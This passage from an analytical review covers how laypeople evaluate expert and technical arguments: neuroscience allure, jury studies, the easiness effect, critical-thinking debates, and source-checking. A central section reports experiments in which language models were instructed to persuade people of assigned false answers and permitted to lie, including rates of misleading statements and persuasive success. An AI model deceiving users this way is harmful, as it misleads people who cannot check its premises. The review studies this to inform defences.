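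This roughly fits the division between outsiders and experts. A reader can spot a circular explanation by comparing it with the finding it is supposed to explain. To dismiss the sentence about the frontal lobes, it helps to know that all thinking involves activity somewhere in the brain, so naming the place doesn't explain the behavior. However, each student rated only three explanations of each type, so the scores are noisy and a weak protective effect could have gone unnoticed.

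Väth and colleagues tested 430 people online, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience, and found that irrelevant brain science raised ratings of explanations mainly among those with less expertise (p < 0.001). But the experts were no better than anyone else at telling good explanations from circular ones. The whole sample did this poorly, rating good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to +3. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study may have missed a moderate advantage for experts.

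Experts did much better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, in which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) tested 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Yet scientists from other fields still preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, so general scientific training apparently wasn't enough to prevent this preference.

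Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a small but reliable effect among laypeople. A broader version of the effect, in which any explanation seems better if it mentions a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding, is less certain. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found it across several sciences in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, but Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) couldn't reproduce it in general in the three preregistered studies of *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*.

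### Testimony that jurors cannot follow

Jurors have to reach a verdict even when they don't understand an expert's explanation. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. One scientist testified for him and another for the company.

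In one version of the testimony, the worker's scientist told the jury in plain language that PCBs caused liver disease in animals, and in the other he spoke technically of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. He also had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The company's scientist always spoke technically and had impressive credentials.

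| Worker's scientist | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimated probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Credentials helped the scientist a great deal when he spoke technically. When he spoke plainly, the modest credentials did slightly better, possibly by chance.

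The verdicts are weaker evidence for this than Cooper and colleagues suggest. Given the group sizes, the first two percentages must be 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. They report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference, but Fisher's exact test on these counts gives about 0.18. The pattern is clearer in the probability estimates, where the reported p-value for the interaction between credentials and complexity is below 0.001. The National Science Foundation, in a summary of Cooper's research, also says that credentials, and whether the expert is paid, matter more when testimony is complex.

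Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who heard plain testimony relied on its content. But the scientist's arguments were equally good in every version, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would have noticed a bad one. Jurors also answered ten true-or-false questions, nine of them about the scientific evidence, and got about seven right. They remembered much of the testimony, but a juror can remember that PCBs caused tumors in rats without knowing how likely they are to have caused one man's cancer.

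Relying on credentials isn't necessarily a mistake, although choosing between experts raises its own problems. The video also had no cross-examination, in which a lawyer might have pointed out weaknesses that the jurors missed. But *Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws in research only some of the time, and that judges and lawyers evaluate expert evidence poorly too.

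### Easy texts and confident readers

Plain language can make readers forget how little they know. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) studied whether the way a text presents science affects how much laypeople rely on their own evaluation of it. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read real articles, some written for the general public and some for experts. The laypeople agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their judgments of them.

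The 2017 study had 73 German participants with varied educational backgrounds, according to Fradera. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that participants had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable after reading popular articles. The researchers suggest that a simplified text may make readers think they already have a fairly complete picture.

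Using real articles makes the study realistic, but popular and expert articles differ in more than difficulty. Experts writing for each other tend to include more detail and more reservations, either of which could make a reader less sure. Agreeing with a claim also isn't an error if the claim is true. The results therefore show that readers became more willing to believe claims and rely on their own judgment, but not that they became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

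Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, found that easy texts made readers rely more on their own judgment only when the claim agreed with what they already believed. The researchers think that a difficult text and an unwelcome claim both remind people of their limits. Most outsiders have few beliefs about a technical question, so often only a difficult text can remind them of those limits.

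In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues gave 1,467 lay readers four short summaries and varied how easy to read and how scientific the writing was. A scientific style affected readers' trust more than ease did. An author who wants to be believed could therefore try to write prose that is easy to follow and sounds scientific, which AI systems can do on almost any subject.

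Scharrer's results seem to conflict with Cooper's, since the scientist with impressive credentials was more convincing when he was hard to follow. But Scharrer's readers had only an article to judge, while Cooper's jurors could also consider who was speaking. A hard text may make people trust their own assessment less and look for someone else to trust, and the jurors had a witness with 45 published articles. This would also explain why his credentials mattered less when he spoke plainly and jurors felt able to judge for themselves.

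### Whether critical thinking is general

If outsiders can check some parts of an argument, schools might be able to teach them to do so in every field. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1980s about whether this is possible. John McPeck held that thinking is always about something in particular, so there is no general skill of critical thinking to teach. On his view, a person learns to think critically about medicine by learning medicine. The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham takes a similar view, based on research about memory and problem solving. He argues that a teacher can tell students to look at an issue from several sides, but students who know little about the issue can't think of the other sides.

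The philosopher Robert Ennis defends general critical thinking but accepts part of this. In 1989 he separated three claims that people often confuse. The first is that people need background knowledge to think well about a subject, and that skills learned in one subject don't automatically carry over to another. The second is that fields differ in what counts as a good reason, as when a mathematician wants a proof but a doctor wants a trial. The third, closest to McPeck's position, is that the idea of a general thinking skill makes no sense. Ennis finds valuable insights in the first two but not in the third, and he objects that all three rest on vague terms such as "domain" and "subject".

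In his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990), McPeck welcomed Ennis's attempt to clarify the question. Other critics were less friendly. *McPeck's Mistakes* (1985), Paul's review of McPeck's book, began with the common complaint that schools teach too much memorization and too little independent thought.

The third claim fits the experiments badly. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave participants logic problems, such as deciding whether creatures called selacians are animals, given that all animals love water and selacians don't. In some of the experiments, participants who scored higher on such problems were also better at spotting circular explanations in psychology. The two tasks share no subject matter, so something general must link them, but it could be general intelligence rather than a skill that schools can teach. The correlations never rose above 0.29. Perrin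 (2024) adds some support with a study of 200 people, in which those who were better with numbers showed fewer biases in judging ordinary science news.

The need for background knowledge has stronger support. Analytic thinking did little to keep people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, and graduate training helped much less outside a person's own field. If a general skill were enough, working scientists in any field should have recognized that a sentence about the frontal lobes was irrelevant. How Wood's students responded to the strength of arguments about the environment also depended on what they could recall about the environment, not on what they could recall about psychological research.

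General reasoning skill and domain knowledge therefore seem to help with different parts of an argument. Davies (2006) takes a similar position in *An 'infusion' approach to critical thinking*, arguing that students need both general principles of reasoning and practice in how each discipline uses them. Ennis recommends that schools teach critical thinking both in a separate course and within other subjects.

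None of these experiments involved teaching, though, so they can't show whether such a course would work. If it did, students who took it should notice the gap in both the flecainide and diuretic arguments. Unless they had also learned some cardiology, they would have no good reason to reject one conclusion and accept the other.

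## AI systems arguing technical questions before people who do not know the field

A reader who doesn't know whether flecainide or a diuretic saves lives may ask an AI system, which can write a fluent case for either drug. If it argues for the wrong one, by mistake or because somebody told it to, she can check the argument's arithmetic and logic but not its premises.

How much a layperson can learn from an AI system's arguments depends on the system's truth advantage, which is how much more often it persuades people when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. If the truth advantage is large, people who listen to AI systems will become more accurate on average, even if half of the arguments they hear are for falsehoods. If it is zero, those arguments will change people's minds without making them more accurate. Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage in four experiments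 in which advisers argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

### Thirty questions and an adviser with an assigned answer

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions: 15 on physics, 6 on probability, 5 on general facts and 4 on logic. In one, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants say whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks, which is less water. In a trial run with 90 students, 19% got this question right. The average for all the questions was 47%, about what guessing would give.

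In the experiments, participants answered every question and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Most then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct. The advisor was usually a language model that had been told to persuade the participant of its assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Jones and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

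The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer, and it succeeded if the participant switched. The experiments differed in whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation and in which question the researchers saved for last.

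| Experiment | Participants making judgments | Told the right answers | Last question (average initial confidence) | Success on the last question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure of (21%) | 79% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure of (23%) | 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | About half of them | Their most confident right answer (95%) | 42% in conversation, 17% with a bare hint |
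| 4 | 263 adults online | Yes | A confident answer, right or wrong (90%) | 71% for AI advisers, 48% for human ones |

In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their last answer rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### How much better the truth did

In many of the conversations, a helpful adviser both told the truth and had a good record, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled participants' first conversations, before the adviser had any record, with the final conversations of the three experiments that varied whether the assigned answer was true. This gave them 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant. The adviser succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one (p = 0.011).

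The AI advisers were very persuasive, but only slightly more so when they were right. If accepting the adviser's answer counts as answering "true", participants had a d' of about 0.32 and a c of about −0.72, which means weak discernment and a strong bias towards agreeing. People who start out right on half of the questions would end up right on 55% of them, because the adviser corrects 81% of their wrong answers but talks them out of 71% of their right ones. In the earlier model of checking an argument, this corresponds to an r(k − f) of only about 0.11.

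Even this small advantage depends partly on a few conversations. In 12 of the 677, the AI adviser gave in and dropped its assigned answer, which it almost never did when arguing for the truth. Without those conversations, its success with falsehoods rises to 73% and the truth advantage just misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). But excluding them may be too strict. As Jones and colleagues point out, an adviser may give in because a participant has understood the question well, which is one way true answers can have an advantage.

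The truth advantage was much larger for people who were sure of their initial answers. The table gives the success rates from the model Jones and colleagues fitted to the 677 conversations.

| Initial confidence | Adviser arguing for the truth | Adviser arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 |

An AI adviser could move unsure participants towards a falsehood about as easily as towards the truth. Confidence made participants much harder to persuade when they were right, but made less difference when they were wrong. This would explain why the first two experiments found no truth advantage on the last question, which was always one that participants were unsure of. Participants reported a confidence of 90% or more for only 21% of all initial answers. Jones and colleagues think that people mostly ask AI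 systems about things they are unsure of. If so, the upper row of the table is closer to everyday use.

The truth advantage also varied by question. It reversed when the question was whether 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, but advisers had more success arguing that it doesn't.

Falsehoods can seem more persuasive than truths in studies where people already answer most questions correctly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports larger effects for deceptive persuasion than for truthful persuasion, but people who met no persuader already got about 70% of the questions right. Truthful persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 30 percentage points, while deceptive persuasion could lower it by up to 70. The success rates in the 677 conversations avoid this problem because they count only attempts to change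 an answer.

### Bare hints, human advisers and track records

In the third experiment, about half of the participants saw only a message in which "the LLM Assistant" named an answer without giving reasons, instead of having a conversation. On the last question, which participants had answered correctly and with great confidence, these hints persuaded them to switch to a false answer 17% of the time, and conversations did so 42% of the time. An AI system's reasons therefore make it much more persuasive, even when its conclusion is false.

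The conversations also seem to help people tell truth from falsehood. Among participants who never learned the right answers, AI advisers in the first four conversations succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Hints succeeded 25% of the time with true answers and 32% with false ones. If true answers had sounded more plausible once somebody suggested them, hints would also have succeeded more often with true answers. The comparison is imperfect because all the true answers came from helpful advisers and all the false ones from unhelpful advisers. In the first conversation, before an adviser's record could matter, the gap was only 65% to 59%.

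In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their adviser instead of GPT-5. The table shows the results for the last question, with d' and c calculated from the success rates.

| Adviser | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |

Participants were more willing to agree with GPT-5 than with human advisers, and seemed worse at telling when it was wrong. The difference in willingness is well established, because AI advisers succeeded more often than human ones across the whole experiment (83% against 65%, including conversations where the adviser agreed with the participant). The difference in discernment is less certain, because the truth advantage did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers (p = 0.27).

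Part of the human truth advantage may arise because people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe. Human advisers answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false.

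Learning the right answers helped participants judge the adviser, though not necessarily its argument. In the first experiment, where participants learned the right answers, helpful AI advisers succeeded on the last question 95% of the time, mixed ones 80% and unhelpful ones 61%. In the second, where participants did not learn them, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and confirmed this. With feedback, helpful AI advisers succeeded in 67% of final conversations and unhelpful ones in 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

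Participants seemed to trust AI advisers from the start and to lose that trust only when they learned of mistakes. Those who met an unhelpful adviser in the first experiment rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its answer to a question they were unsure of. They were about as likely to think it had made honest mistakes as to think somebody had instructed it to mislead them.

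### Why confidence seemed to protect people but expertise did not

Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability more highly were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40), although the effect of confidence suggests that knowledge protects people. Someone who is sure that the water level in the pool goes down may know why, and the adviser then has to overcome a reason instead of a hunch. People with a greater need for cognition were harder to persuade. An increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of about 4 percentage points in the adviser's success. Jones and colleagues suggest that being willing to think carefully may be more useful than expertise for resisting persuasion.

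That conclusion needs caution, because resisting persuasion is different from telling true claims from false ones. Someone who knows physics should reject false arguments about physics more often than other people do, but she should also accept true ones more readily when she is wrong. If a study mixes true and false arguments, these effects could cancel out, and she would look no harder to persuade than anyone else. People with a high need for cognition may have rejected more arguments of both kinds, which would be a response bias. To find out, the researchers would need to compare how each trait affects responses to true and to false arguments.

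The expertise ratings were also a weak measure of knowledge. Participants' ratings ranged from no expertise (19%) to advanced (3%), and each one-unit increase was associated with only about 2 percentage points more accuracy on the initial questions. There may have been little knowledge to detect. Scores in the first experiment ranged from 30% to 67%, and 123 people answering 30 questions by coin toss would probably produce a slightly wider range. With so few experts, the experiment can't show much about the effects of expertise.

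The evidence for need for cognition isn't strong either. It was one of ten traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. After a correction for testing all ten, it was significantly linked to changes in confidence (p = 0.009) but not quite significantly to the adviser's success (p = 0.054). People who enjoy thinking also tend to know more, so some of the protection may have come from knowledge that wasn't captured in the ratings.

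Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with a confidence of 90% or more. If confident people who didn't know the answer were as likely to be right as wrong, another 45% of these answers were right by luck. The remaining 10% came from knowledge, which is about 18% of the confident answers that were right.

A small group like this could account for the whole effect of confidence. Suppose that, among people who were confident and right, those who knew the answer never gave in, and the 82% who were right by luck gave in as often as confident people who were wrong, 77% of the time. An adviser arguing for a falsehood would then persuade 82% × 77%, or about 63%, of the people who were confident and right, which is close to the fitted figure of 60%. The calculation is rough, and it probably understates how many people knew the answer, because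 many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. But it shows how knowledge could protect the few people who had it even though a broad rating of expertise predicted nothing.

The confidence effect could also come from the arguments. AI advisers used mathematics and appealed to scientific principles more often when they argued for the truth. Confident people who were wrong therefore heard better arguments than confident people who were right, which may be why they changed their minds more often.

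### Explanations attached to news headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested reflection and self-rated knowledge with a much older model, GPT-3. The researchers had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements, then chose one honest and one deceptive explanation for each. The 1,192 American participants rated the truth of 20 statements from 1 to 5, saw the AI system's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their rating.

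A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Neither reflection nor self-rated knowledge protected people. Scores on three items from the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference to the effect of deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (by 0.18 points per standard deviation, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason and call for a study that tests knowledge objectively. Participants also rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so believing a headline may have made them feel better informed.

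Danry and colleagues also compared valid explanations, which would prove the verdict if they were true, with invalid ones. Invalid explanations were less persuasive for false headlines (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). In one sentence of the preprint, Danry and colleagues write that invalid explanations "increase" belief, but the negative coefficient, the section's heading and the abstract show that belief fell. The result fits the idea that people can notice bad logic without knowing the subject, and Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize it.

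The evidence for this is limited, though. If people noticed bad logic, they should have believed true headlines more when the AI system's argument against them was invalid. But the coefficient for true headlines was also negative (−0.31, p = 0.13), so if anything people believed them less. That result could be due to chance, but together the two results look more like general doubt than discernment. The researchers also didn't assign validity at random, so the headlines with valid explanations may have differed in other ways from those with invalid ones.

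A mislabeled example in the preprint shows how easily a study can miss the effect of knowledge. The preprint lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used those labels, it would have counted a participant who knew this as fooled by the AI system. The item was a trivia statement, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

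### Who catches an AI system's mistakes

People can miss an AI system's errors even when the system isn't lying. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 when each gave the answer it rated most likely. They chose multiple-choice questions from a large collection that runs from high-school to professional level, selecting ones on which the systems' internal confidence ranged from low to high. The systems got about half of them right. Participants read an answer with an explanation, estimated the chance that it was correct, and then chose an answer themselves.

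Participants rarely improved on the AI systems' answers. They got 51% of questions right with GPT-3.5, which got 52% right alone, and 45% with PaLM 2, which got 47% alone. They chose the AI system's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI system's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues also calculated how often a participant would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored about 59% on answers from GPT-3.5 and 60% on answers from PaLM 2, while the systems' own internal probabilities scored about 75%. Under the usual assumptions, 59% corresponds to a d' of about 0.32, the same as for the AI advisers that had permission to lie. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but people evidently find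 it hard to spot an AI system's errors even when the system is not being deceptive.

Participants who expected to get at least half of the questions on a topic right were not reliably better at spotting errors on it. Longer explanations made participants more confident but not more discerning. When the system's wording happened to match its internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. A person who realizes that answer B is doubtful still doesn't know whether to choose A, C or D.

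Someone who knows the subject can sometimes supply the right answer. In an experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, people who talked with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and took the model's answer when they didn't. People can do better than the model this way without finding a flaw in its reasoning. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. If the explanation is right, people will contribute less as models learn more of what people know.

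Few studies directly compare experts with novices. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software platform certification questions about it and let them consult an AI assistant. On questions where they consulted the standard assistant, novices got 49% right, intermediate users 56% and experts 68%. The study included only five novices, four intermediate users and four experts, and it can't show whether the experts caught the assistant's mistakes or just knew more of the answers. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work as showing that experts are better at disregarding statements that AI systems make up.

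*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people who rated their own expertise higher did resist persuasion more. In the experiment, 240 Americans with experience of the stock market ranked three real companies with their names hidden, then talked with an AI system that argued for an assigned ranking. Afterwards, 47% changed their ranking. The 37% of participants who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved less towards the AI system's ranking than the others did. The student samples included far fewer self-described experts, which may be why an effect appeared here. But this analysis was exploratory, and because no ranking was the correct one, the study can't show whether the experts were right to resist.

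None of these experiments measured participants' knowledge of the field and then compared how they responded to true and false arguments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* leaves the role of prior knowledge to future research. An experiment could test pharmacists and engineers on both pharmacology and engineering, then have a current AI system argue for true and false answers in each field. Each group would be experts in one field and novices in the other, so a general difference in intelligence or caution couldn't explain the result.

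### Why a capable persuader is harder to judge

People who don't know a field often look for outward signs that a speaker is wrong, such as hesitation, contradictions, absurd invented facts, or giving in under questioning. A capable AI system shows fewer of these signs. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in when it defended a false answer, but GPT-5 didn't give in once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most, but on the remaining questions it had still given in 4.6% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of the conversations where it argued for a falsehood, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

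Perhaps only people who know the field can use the signs that remain. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of its conversations for false answers and 5% of those for true ones. Human advisers did so in 88% and 35%; the 35% reflects the many who invented facts to support true answers. A judge who recognized every false statement, and rejected any argument that contained one, would judge about 96% of GPT-5's arguments correctly and about 77% of the human ones. Participants actually judged about 58% of GPT-5's final arguments correctly and 66% of the human ones, so they did worse with GPT-5 even though its false statements were a better guide to the truth.

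The kinds of errors suggest why. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, which many people can reject at once. An AI adviser, discussing the question of whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, claimed that Everest would stand about 0.15 millimeters high on a 57-millimeter ball. The correct figure is about 0.04 millimeters, but to find the mistake a participant has to know the height of Everest and the diameter of the Earth and then do the division.

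Style is also a poor guide to whether an answer is true, since an AI system can use the same style either way. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI responses that varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. An AI system can therefore be more persuasive when it sounds slightly unsure, so readers can't treat a measured tone as a sign of honesty.

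Some evidence suggests that the truth advantage may disappear as AI systems improve. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Akbir Khan and others on consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. Judges agreed more often with stronger AI systems and became less accurate as a result.

The experiments on technical questions don't establish such a trend. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Jones and colleagues never compared it with GPT-4.5 under the same conditions. The comparison between GPT-5 and human advisers also doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference, because GPT-5 had more knowledge, wrote messages about four times as long and could easily argue against its own view. Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% also correctly identified it as an AI system.

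Stronger systems might have a larger truth advantage if they explained true answers clearly enough for people to check the reasons themselves. The systems in these experiments had little chance to do so, because their messages were short (a median of 237 characters in the fourth experiment) and conversations typically lasted about six messages. It is also unclear whether the AI advisers had an advantage because their answers were true. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would usually have given the true answers anyway, so they may have argued better for those answers because their training favored them. If so, the advantage would disappear or reverse on questions that an AI system gets wrong.

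## What can stand in for missing knowledge

A patient who asks an AI system about flecainide can't study cardiology before she decides whether to take it. But she can look into who is making the claim, ask for the facts she lacks, hear another AI system argue the opposite, or check a few parts of the argument herself. Any of these might improve her judgment without making her an expert, but each requires something she may not have.

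### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. She has no opinions about their field, or none that she trusts, so she can't judge the experts by whether they agree with her. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use instead.

| Evidence | What the novice can do | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See who answers the other's points | A practiced speaker can seem better informed |
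| Agreement from other experts | Count how many are on each side | Many of them may be repeating one person |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Compare degrees, posts and ratings | The people who award them may share the expert's mistakes |
| Interests and biases | Look for a reason to shade the truth | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track records | Check past answers that anyone can now verify | She often can't find any |

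Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice has no way of knowing whether it is true, and exoteric if she can find out. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice can rarely check the reasons for a conclusion. But she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because people can be coached to give them and an AI system can produce them for either side.

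Counting experts is also less informative than it looks. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a second expert endorses the claim too, the odds rise by a further factor of:

P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

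If the second expert is equally good and formed her view independently, this factor is also 4, and a claim that started at even odds is about 94% likely to be true. If she repeats whatever her colleague says, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the claim stays at 80%. If she agrees with 90% of her colleague's correct endorsements and 60% of the mistaken ones, the factor is 1.5 and the claim rises to about 86%.

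By this reasoning, a thousand devoted followers who agree with their leader add no evidence for the leader's claim. Someone who asks the same AI system a question in several conversations and gets the same answer each time may likewise learn little after the first.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle and argues that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds if the novice already knows how reliable the leader is. If she doesn't, followers who checked his record before choosing him are evidence that the record is good.

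An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Credentials are also easy to find, and jurors relied on them when testimony was technical. But credentials ultimately depend on agreement with the people who award them.

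Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody standing there on that day will know. Someone who keeps predicting such events correctly must know something that others don't. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can see whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once she has verified a few experts this way, she can extend some trust to the people they trained or recommend. Participants in the experiments with AI advisers also used track records when they learned the right answers and stopped believing advisers who had been wrong.

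Observing outcomes can stand in for missing knowledge only if the outcome that matters is visible. Doctors who prescribed flecainide could see that it stopped extra heartbeats, but the additional deaths became clear only when researchers compared large groups of patients.

Goldman describes the novice's prospects as "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better justified answer.

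### Looking things up online

A novice on the internet often has to judge a source she has never heard of. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates did this on live websites. Participants thought aloud while they looked into issues such as bullying, the minimum wage and teacher tenure (journal version, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*).

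Historians and students were often misled by features that anyone can fake, such as an official appearance. They tended to read "vertically", staying on the page and studying it closely. The fact-checkers skimmed the page and then opened other sites to find out who was behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They also looked over a list of search results before choosing one. The fact-checkers quickly found credible information when asked who had paid for a lawsuit in California, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*.

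Historians evaluate sources for a living, so their difficulties suggest that careful reading and expertise in another field aren't enough. The fact-checkers knew which sites are reliable and how search engines rank results. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students did leave the page but searched badly, for example by not putting quotation marks around exact phrases or by clicking on whatever ranked highest. Lateral reading therefore seems to substitute knowledge of the web for knowledge of many fields. But the sample included only ten fact-checkers, who may have differed from the historians in other ways.

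Searching helps ordinary readers much less. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles with and without an online search. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common rating counted as the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true.

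| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | Same people before and after, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, new articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, new articles, search required | +10.7 | +15 |

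Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. It also tended to raise belief in true ones, although the increases in Experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. Much of the effect is therefore a response bias towards "true". In Experiments 1 and 5, belief rose slightly more for true articles than for false ones, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In the other three, belief rose more for false articles, so searching may have made people's discernment worse. In Experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

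Aslett and colleagues trace the problem to "data voids", topics or phrases for which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. In the fifth experiment they recorded what participants searched for. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". An unreliable site turned up in 63% of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine" and in none of those that used "famine" without it.

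A reader needs some knowledge of a subject even to search for more. If she knows the subject, she might recognize "engineered famine" as a phrase that reliable sources don't use and leave it out of her search, but if she doesn't, she has to take her search terms from the article she is trying to check.

People who saw only very reliable search results were about as likely to believe a false article as people who didn't search. This comparison can't prove that unreliable results caused false beliefs, because the people who got them had typed different queries and may have differed in other ways, such as how well they understood the web.

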